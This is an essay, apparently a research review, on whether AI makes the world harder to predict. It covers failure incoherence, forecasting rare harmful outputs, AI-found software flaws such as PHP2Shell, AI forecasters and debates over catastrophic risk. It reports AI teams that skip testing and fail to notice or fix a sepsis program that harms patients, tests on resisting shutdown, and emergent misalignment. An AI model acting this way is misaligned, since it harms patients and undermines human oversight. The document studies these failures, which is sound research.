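Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system always answers 12, while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It would be 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. (For multiple-choice questions they use a version of the formula that compares probabilities.)

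The researchers tested four models or families of models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, repairs to real software, and questions about risky behaviour such as resisting being switched off. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

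In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions stayed equally inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In the step-by-step task, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so larger models learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

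Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, that would support the amplification view, because people have long experience with industrial accidents, while the most distinctive danger in the novelty view is a system that carries out a plan of its own. I would not put much weight on this evidence. Nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Hägele and colleagues also worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly chosen objective.

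Variance may also matter less than bias when many systems act at once. Suppose variance accounts for 90 per cent of a model's squared error. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to one thirty-second of its former size, so that it accounts for only about 22 per cent of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found that variance did fall at this rate when they averaged answers from o4-mini. Across thousands of copies of a model, shared mistakes would therefore matter more than random ones, but only where errors can offset one another. In a hospital, for example, keeping one patient too long does not make up for wrongly discharging another.

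### Forecasting rare failures

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send popular models billions of queries a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing may occur regularly in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of such failures with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

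Their method depends on the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if it has never done so. They estimate this probability, p, for every query in the test, either by asking for many answers or, more cheaply, by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence. They then convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. For the most dangerous queries, the theory suggests a straight line:

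ψ(n) = A + B ln n

where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit the constants A and B to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

To see what this implies, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad answer, and that one query in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the other rows:

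| Number of queries | Forecast chance that the most dangerous one produces the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but at least one user would probably find a query that produces bad behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

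Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, 72 per cent of forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but developers mainly need to know whether a failure is likely at all.

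These results show that the statistics of extremes can work for AI, and under better conditions than for wars or epidemics. In the worked example of global shocks, the 36 events that were large enough to use were spread over more than 1,100 years. A laboratory can generate 100,000 queries and calculate a probability for each one, including those that never cause harm.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, but real attackers learn from one another, and users find new applications. A developer also has to name a harmful behaviour before measuring its probability. In 2024 nobody would have thought to check whether training a model on flawed code makes it praise Hitler. The method therefore handles fat tails much better than the problem Kay and King describe, in which the list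 of possible outcomes is incomplete.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work together, but good behaviour by one agent does not guarantee good behaviour by a team. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found this, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later set out to explain it. The later study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same model.

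In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

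With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not make worse teams on every task, however. On the next task, a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither testing one agent nor testing the same team on another task would have reliably predicted how the team performed.

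Members of a team were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to fix it if they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents, although the link was much weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system.

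This resembles the kind of surprise the amplification view describes, in which a familiar failing appears in a new place and a familiar remedy reduces it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams that include other companies' models may behave differently.

### Machines without blueprints

Designers of ordinary engineered systems also get surprised. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 even though NASA had drawings of every part, and sociologists have blamed the disaster partly on how NASA made decisions. But engineers who investigate an accident can usually compare what a part did with what its designer meant it to do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that AI developers have no design like this to check against, because training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data and nobody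 chooses what each one does. They therefore consider AI fundamentally less predictable than traditional engineered systems.

Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can estimate probabilities, as Jones and colleagues do, but they have little basis for such guarantees. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI designs that can be proved safe.

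AI is unusual among machines in having no blueprint, but people have managed other things without one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They relied on trials and long experience. Medicine may therefore be a better comparison for AI than bridge-building, although new AI models arrive every few months, faster than new drugs usually do, and can write software.

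None of these experiments tests the central claim of the novelty view. Researchers, or models used in their place, could check whether an answer was harmful, a diagnosis was wrong or a sum was correct. Yampolskiy's proof concerns a mind whose decisions people cannot follow, and researchers studying such a mind would first need a way to tell when their predictions had failed.

The experiments also leave out how people and institutions react to an AI system. Srinivasan and colleagues can count the sepsis cases that a program misses, but they test it on stored patient records. In a real hospital, doctors might overrule the program or gradually stop checking it, managers might cut staff because of it, and a rival company might sell a cheaper version. Predicting those effects would require knowing how people respond to the system, which no number of extra laboratory runs would show.

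## Signs of changing predictability in the economy, software security and forecasting

Companies, hospitals and governments have used modern AI for long enough that ordinary records may show whether the world has become harder to predict. The simplest test would be to apply one fixed forecasting rule to the same quantities every year and see whether its errors grow. Few people keep records for this purpose, though economists and security analysts have some that are nearly suitable. Attributing any growth in errors to AI would also require a comparison with a similar economy or industry that does not use it.

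### Doubt about AI in the economy

At the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a research centre in London, Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty about AI from newspaper articles. He started with about 34,000 articles that a news database had filed under AI. An article counts towards his monthly index if it contains at least one term from each of three lists:

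- AI, including company and product names such as Nvidia and ChatGPT
- the economy, with words such as "growth", "wage" and "job"
- uncertainty, with words such as "risk", "unknown" and "volatile"

Many of these words are common in business news. A story about the risk that slower growth at Nvidia poses to its shareholders would count, although it hardly concerns how AI will change the economy. Reyes also says that the index mixes risk with uncertainty, as Knight defined them. The index measures how often journalists connect AI with doubt, not how accurate forecasts were.

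The index rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with peaks around the releases of GPT-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Over the same period, the usual measures of economic uncertainty stayed fairly low. During the Covid pandemic the reverse happened. Reyes takes the weak correlation as evidence that uncertainty about AI is distinct from general economic uncertainty, but the usual measures are more informative about predictability. One of them, the VIX, is calculated from option prices and reflects how much traders expect American shares to move over the next month. Another estimates the size of the unforecastable part of economic data. If AI had made the American economy much harder to predict by April 2025, when Reyes's data end, both should have risen.

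They could still have missed uncertainty about the longer run, since the VIX measures expected volatility over only the next month. Economists disagree about the longer run. The estimates Reyes collects range from a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent in American output over ten years to a gain of 7 per cent in world output.

To estimate what doubt about AI does to the American economy, Reyes first has to separate it from hope, because the same news often raises both. He removes the part of the index that moves with general coverage of AI and the economy, then keeps what is left only for months with a dated event, such as a major model release or a new regulation. A policy brief from August, *Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026), gives these results for a typical unexpected rise in uncertainty (one standard deviation):

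| | Effect of the rise | Share of forecast error two years ahead that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings | Fall 0.1%, with no recovery | 21.8% |
| Hours worked | Fall nearly 0.2%, recover after about ten months | 18.5% |
| Share prices | Fall 0.3%, then recover | 2.2% |
| Employment | Almost no change | 1.9% |
| Industrial production | Falls slightly, then recovers | 0.7% |

The last column refers to squared errors, so completely removing this source of uncertainty would reduce the typical error in wage forecasts by about 12 per cent. That is a noticeable effect, but wages have not necessarily become harder to predict, because other sources of error may have shrunk.

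The estimates also depend heavily on the method. In an earlier account, *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, Reyes put the fall in share prices at about 1.1 per cent, nearly four times the later figure. A simpler method that does not separate doubt from hope shows a rise in share prices instead. Only 29 of the 112 months of data come after the release of ChatGPT.

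Reyes thinks wages fall because workers bargain less confidently when their employer might automate their jobs, even if it never does. He also argues that this uncertainty accumulates because each new AI model raises further questions about what the next one will do, whereas uncertainty about who will govern ends with an election. But he takes this point from a 1996 work about technology in general, so it fits the amplification view at least as well as the novelty view.

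There is no similar economy without AI to compare with the American one. Reyes compares industries and finds that employment fell most in information, finance and professional services, where AI can do many of the tasks. But those industries may also respond differently to interest rates. An earlier technology might be a better comparison. The news database goes back to 1979, so a researcher could build the same index for the internet in the 1990s and see whether wages responded in the same way.

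### A hundred thousand software flaws

In software security, the evidence consists of counts of actual events. Several hundred organisations assign public identifying numbers, called CVEs, to reported flaws that attackers could use. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150, according to a separate count that was running slightly lower than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, as *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) also reports. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the 100,222 flaws, or about 1.4 per cent.

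This looks like the same process running faster, since people have searched programs for flaws for decades and AI speeds up the search. The flaws that AI finds also don't seem unusually dangerous. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, VulnCheck, 2026) identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent. Still, this resembles the worked example in which shocks come faster while their sizes follow the same curve.

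The danger can still grow while the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays level. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45 per cent. He concluded that the threat from AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped. But if VulnCheck's November figure counts the same thing, attackers started exploiting another 868 flaws in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. The exploited share has stayed level because the number of exploited flaws is growing about as fast as the number of recorded ones.

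Attacks also seem to be coming sooner. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Part of this drop may reflect rapid growth in the number of new flaws, because it means more of the flaws available to attackers are recent. Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

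The share of published flaws that are exploited is a doubtful statistic. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, omits it because the number of published flaws has grown partly as more organisations gained the right to issue identifiers. The share was 2.7 per cent in late 2023, so it has been stable only recently. The number of exploited flaws recorded also depends on who is looking for them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records program in November and saw attackers use eight of its flaws, five of them within a day of the flaw receiving an identifier. None of the eight was in the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

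Forecasts of the yearly total test predictability more directly. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes one every February. In 2025 its average error was 7.48 per cent, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. For 2026 its central forecast was 59,427, with a 90 per cent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673. By mid-November the count was 69 per cent above the central forecast.

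The count kept accelerating during the year. These monthly rates combine figures from three sources whose methods differ slightly:

| Period | New flaws per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | About 4,000 |
| January to April 2026 | About 5,100 |
| May to August 2026 | About 9,400 |
| September to mid-November 2026 | About 17,000 |

At the latest pace, the year would end with about 128,000 flaws, outside FIRST's range. Forecasters who updated their estimates during the year were also wrong. In early May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised its estimate for the year to 65,632, but the count by mid-November was already more than 50 per cent higher than that.

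FIRST's predicted range for 2025 allowed for a large error, and Computer Weekly reports that the total fell within it but only 28 short of the top, which led the association to review its methods. Its much wider range for 2026 is roughly what Taleb and Cirillo recommend when forecasters have reason to doubt their own margins of error.

It is unclear how much of the miss was due to AI. Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess up to April to two organisations that had scaled up dramatically, and says software had not suddenly become less secure. To isolate AI's effect, analysts would need a comparison group of programs that nobody had searched with AI. They could roughly approximate this by comparing open-source programs, whose code any AI tool can read, with programs whose code is secret.

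### The PHP flaws

A count of flaws gives each one equal weight, although a few matter far more than the rest. About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers did not fix them. In 2026 a team called Calif, with some help from AI, turned the bugs into working attacks that could take over a large part of the web.

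PHP's maintainers released fixes for PHP2Shell on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit it on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Whittaker reports that the patching largely averted a wave of hacked websites.

The PHP case supports the novelty view better than the doubling of the yearly count does. Experts had already examined these bugs and ruled out the dangerous outcome, so people had some reason to think their list of possible outcomes was complete. But skilled people worked with the AI, and security researchers have often exploited bugs that others had dismissed. We don't know how often they would do so without AI. Researchers could find out by giving old bugs marked as harmless to teams with and without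 AI tools, then counting how many each team exploits.

The yearly total counts the two PHP flaws the same as two flaws in an obscure program. If attackers had moved faster, those two might have done more damage than all the others recorded in 2026, since a single event can dominate the total when damage is fat-tailed. The 1.4 per cent figure does not measure this danger. To measure it, analysts would need to record the damage from each attack, and they would still have very few large events to study.

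### AI systems as forecasters

AI could also make the world easier to predict, at least for people who can use it to forecast. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its score is

score = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of October:

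| Forecaster | Score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language models | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Someone who always says 50 per cent | 50 | 0.25 |

Ordinary people eliminate almost half the squared error of someone who always says 50 per cent. Harford correctly remarks that their scores, like those of ordinary language models, are much closer to guessing than to perfection, but perfection is probably out of reach for anyone, since some of the events may depend on chance.

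The institute announced in July that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that Cassi AI's leading system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. ForecastBench takes some questions from regular data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the second kind, superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system was slightly ahead.

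This happened sooner than most people had expected. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that the median date on the institute's panel was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Trend extrapolation came closer. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute had projected parity for late 2026 by extending a straight line through earlier results.

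Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares AI systems' answers to today's questions with answers superforecasters gave to other questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but this objection seems right. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide more recent results, but the forecasters might still work alone.

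Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for many questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any forecaster had improved on them. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price they saw. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the few in so large a group who would seem to succeed by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

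The *Financial Times* found much the same when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, they put the chance of a rate cut in September 2025 at 100 per cent, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. This one forecast is weak evidence of an advantage, since the market also expected the cut.

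So far, AI has probably made good forecasts cheaper but not much better than the best human forecasts. That could still matter a great deal, since most decision-makers cannot afford a team of superforecasters. But most of the questions resolved so far have been short-term and rich in data, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can predict inventions or social change further ahead. Testing this would require AI systems and teams of superforecasters to answer the same long-range questions on the same day, without seeing market prices.

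### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's reactions to a forecast can also make it wrong, and more data or intelligence cannot always prevent this. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the government does not prepare and a 10 per cent chance if it does, and the government prepares whenever the published forecast is 50 per cent or more. Any single published number will be wrong, because a forecast of 50 per cent or more makes the true chance 10 per cent, and a lower forecast makes it 60 per cent. Like chaos in weather systems, this would limit even a superintelligence, though the forecaster could avoid the contradiction by publishing the chance of an attack both with and without preparation.

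With milder reactions, an accurate forecast can exist. If the risk would be 60 per cent without precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast leads people to lower the risk by half a point, then a forecast of 40 per cent is correct, because the precautions remove 20 points. But the forecaster has to know how people will respond as well as what would happen if they did nothing. Such forecasts are also hard to score. Someone who had predicted mass hacking through the PHP flaws would have turned out wrong, perhaps because people took warnings like that one seriously.

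Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Depositors might stay calm if a trusted AI system put their bank's chance of failing at 5 per cent, but rush to withdraw their money if the figure were 90 per cent. Either forecast could then be accurate, so whoever publishes it has some power to choose the outcome. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that we can be certain of a person's future movements only by controlling them. Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies would own the best forecasting systems.

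He also worries about what people would lose if they stopped making forecasts themselves. Experts and officials who plan together for several possible futures learn from the exercise even if their predictions are poor, so an organisation that simply bought its probabilities from an AI system might be less prepared for an event not on the system's list. Tetlock and two colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

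When rivals both have good forecasters, their behaviour may become harder to predict. Suppose a footballer takes 60 per cent of his penalties to the left. A goalkeeper whose AI system notices this can dive left every time and guess correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the footballer gets an equally good system, it will show him that his habit loses him goals, and he can choose sides at random. The goalkeeper will then be right only half the time, although both players have better forecasters than before. Similarly, share traders who expect a price to rise tomorrow buy today, which removes the predictable part of the rise.

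This depends on the rivals having opposed interests. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both want to be predictable, and so do companies negotiating a long contract. Good forecasters might therefore make conflicts harder to predict and cooperation easier. MacIntyre's comparison of social life to a game already covers such cases, so the mechanism is old even if AI makes it more common. Researchers could look for it in auctions, betting markets and online games by comparing cases where one side, both sides or neither side uses AI forecasters.

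## What the two views imply about catastrophe and policy

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone knows whether AI will make the world harder to predict. Cowen thinks America should press ahead. In his Marginal Revolution essay, he imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway and people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. With AI, he argues, they may at least get something in return. He expects it to make intelligence widely available, help with other threats to human survival and prolong American dominance a little. He thinks an international agreement to slow down is out of reach, and he sees no case for waiting while China builds the technology. He also supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems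 pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduced this argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine, and he called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He could not identify the strongest version of Cowen's case, so he answered three possible versions.

In the first version, things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for alien starships, but it would be odd to conclude that this one is harmless. With AI, people can choose whichever base rate suits them. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also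 counts about a dozen cases in which a species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Users of the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

The estimated risk depends heavily on which comparison is used, as a rule of thumb that goes back to Laplace shows. To estimate the chance that something will happen next time, add one to the number of times it has happened, add two to the number of opportunities, and divide the first result by the second. The inventions give 1/102, or about 1 per cent, and the species give 13/14, or about 93 per cent. Someone who gives the species a weight of one tenth gets a risk of about 10 per cent, and someone who gives them a weight of one third gets about 32 per cent. Nearly all of either figure comes from the weight given to the species. People who hold the amplification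 view favour the inventions and people who hold the novelty view favour the species, so both sides can get roughly the answer they started with. Neither comparison is good, because the first list, like Cowen's examples, could not include an invention that killed everyone, and nobody designed or tested the species on the second.

The second version of the argument Alexander describes is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. He replies that, by this reasoning, anyone could lower the risk from the starship by inventing more stories in which the aliens are harmless, such as one in which their religion requires them to hand out gingerbread. The third version is that we should treat the risk from AI as zero because nobody can prove that AI will be dangerous. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors found no studies of whether the new coronavirus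 spread between people and told the public to relax.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a problem too. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, a person who knew nothing about AI would give 50 per cent each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". These add up to 150 per cent, but at most one of the three can happen, so the total cannot exceed 100. We can't work out how to divide up the possibilities from ignorance alone. Alexander's estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction must therefore have another basis, and he says it comes from having thought about the question a lot.

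The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen line by line. He does not think the danger depends on any specific scenario. If people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself and pursue goals, he expects it to take control of the future by one route or another. He also thinks that when people first used fire, they could have made a fair prediction about its effects: humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals need. That prediction is vague, but it would have been useful to the other animals.

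Mowshowitz adds that real agnosticism should make us more worried, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that humans value. This argument has the same weakness as the bloxors example. Developers train an AI system on human writing and test it before selling it, rather than picking one at random from all possible arrangements of matter. The two sides disagree about how much this training and testing helps.

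### What remains of Cowen's case

In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI 6 Agents of Change*, Cowen said that Alexander had misrepresented him and ignored his main point, that all this is happening anyway. He also complained that Alexander had left out China, Knightian uncertainty and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered across a society. He suggested that people cannot make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

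This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. If every option is a gamble, the dangers of going ahead are not enough reason to hold back, because holding back might be more dangerous. But choosing between two gambles requires comparing them, and Cowen's comparison relies on forecasts. He predicts that China will build advanced AI if America waits, that governments will not reach an agreement and that AI will extend American power. These are medium-term predictions of the kind he says nobody can make.

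Alexander answered by comparing AI with climate change. If China will not stop burning coal, he argued, that is a serious obstacle to stopping climate change but no reason to give up. Mowshowitz finds the comparison encouraging, though he points out that people were lucky that clean energy turned out cheap enough to compete.

Some evidence supports Cowen's point about learning. Researchers had not predicted emergent misalignment. They discovered it when a model they had trained went wrong, and within months they could often reverse it. But learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can correct them.

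Cowen also doesn't make clear how large he thinks the risk is. He calls it a "distant possibility", which Alexander complains could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether philosophers who dismiss the danger from AI think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't.

### The Stockholm exchange

A similar ambiguity appeared in a November 2026 argument between two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. In a video for the institute, Hattiangadi said there is no rational basis for concern about smarter-than-human AI, because anyone who knew how a machine could build it would already have done so.

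Häggström points out that her conclusion could mean either that smarter-than-human AI is very unlikely by 2030 or that we should ignore it however likely it is. He rejects both readings. The argument is not specific to AI, so it would apply to every technology that does not exist yet. It would rule out Einstein and Szilard's letter, as well as economists' forecasts of growth, since growth comes mainly from new technology. Häggström adds that ignoring technologies until they exist leaves people to learn by trial and error. That has served humanity well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the design. Trial and error would fail if the first serious mistake with a superintelligence left nobody to learn from it.

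Hattiangadi's argument also assumes that people must understand how a machine will do something before they can build it. AI developers already build systems without this understanding, because they train them instead of designing each part. But her complaint is still partly right, because Häggström shows only that people can have good reason to worry about a technology before they know how to build it, not that smarter-than-human AI is likely by 2030. On that question, he refers readers to technical studies of whether AI research can speed itself up.

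### How doubt raises the risk

When the size of disasters has a fat tail, uncertainty about how fat the tail is can be a reason for more concern. Suppose an analyst is certain that the tail exponent is 1.5. The chance that a disaster exceeds 100 times the base size is then 100^(−1.5), or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the analyst thinks the exponent is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If it is 1, the chance is 1 per cent, and if it is 2, the chance is 0.01 per cent. The average exponent is still 1.5, but the average chance is about 0.5 per cent, five times the original figure, because an exponent of 1 raises the chance by far more than an exponent of 2 lowers it.

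For a disaster x times the base size, doubt multiplies the probability by

(√x + 1/√x)/2

so its effect grows with the size of the disaster:

| Size of disaster | Exponent certainly 1.5 | Exponent equally likely to be 1 or 2 | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 3.2% | 5.5% | 1.7 |
| More than 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| More than 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
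| More than 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 500 |

Doubt can also lower the estimated risk. An analyst who was certain that the exponent was 1, and then conceded that it might equally be 2, would cut the estimated risk of the 100-fold disaster in half. Doubt tends to pull extreme estimates towards the middle, so it should make someone who was sure that AI is safe more worried and someone who was 98 per cent sure of disaster less worried.

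### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in work on climate change. His "dismal theorem" starts from the idea that an extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction c of its present level, an extra dollar becomes 1/c^η times as valuable, where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

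Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. To value a dollar set aside for these futures, we multiply each probability by the value of a dollar in that case and add the results. They are 1, 10, 100 and so on, so the sum is infinite. The worst cases dominate because the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls. Weitzman showed that something similar happens when economists estimate the spread of future growth from past data. Any limited record leaves some doubt about the spread, and that doubt is enough to make the total infinite.

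Taken literally, this result means people today should give up almost everything to leave slightly more for the worst possible futures. Weitzman instead took it as a warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when nobody can put a limit on the possible damage.

His critics mostly attacked the assumption about the value of a dollar. William Nordhaus objected that it would require a society to spend almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, which no society does. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra dollar must have an upper limit, and that the infinity disappears once economists set one. Depending on the limit, a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

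These criticisms seem right, but the answer now depends on where economists set the limit. Setting it amounts to deciding how bad the end of civilisation would be, which they cannot work out from climate data. AI adds a further problem, because both going ahead and delaying may have a fat tail. If Cowen is right that AI could help prevent other catastrophes, delay also carries some chance of ruin, and comparing one infinite loss with another gives no guidance.

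### Single estimates of doom

Many people in AI summarise the danger as one number, "P(doom)", the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Tetlock taught forecasters to set a deadline and then check whether they were right. Harford notes that this is not fully satisfactory for a prediction that everyone will be dead, since nobody could check it if it came true.

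Harford also objects that even a correct numerical forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but did not think seriously about what form it would take. Much of it went into laptops and games consoles, and even a perfect forecast of the total would not have alerted the company to that.

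Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to make the question easier to check. In it, AI systems estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is incompatible with these, since a disaster that killed everyone within a decade would also be one that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

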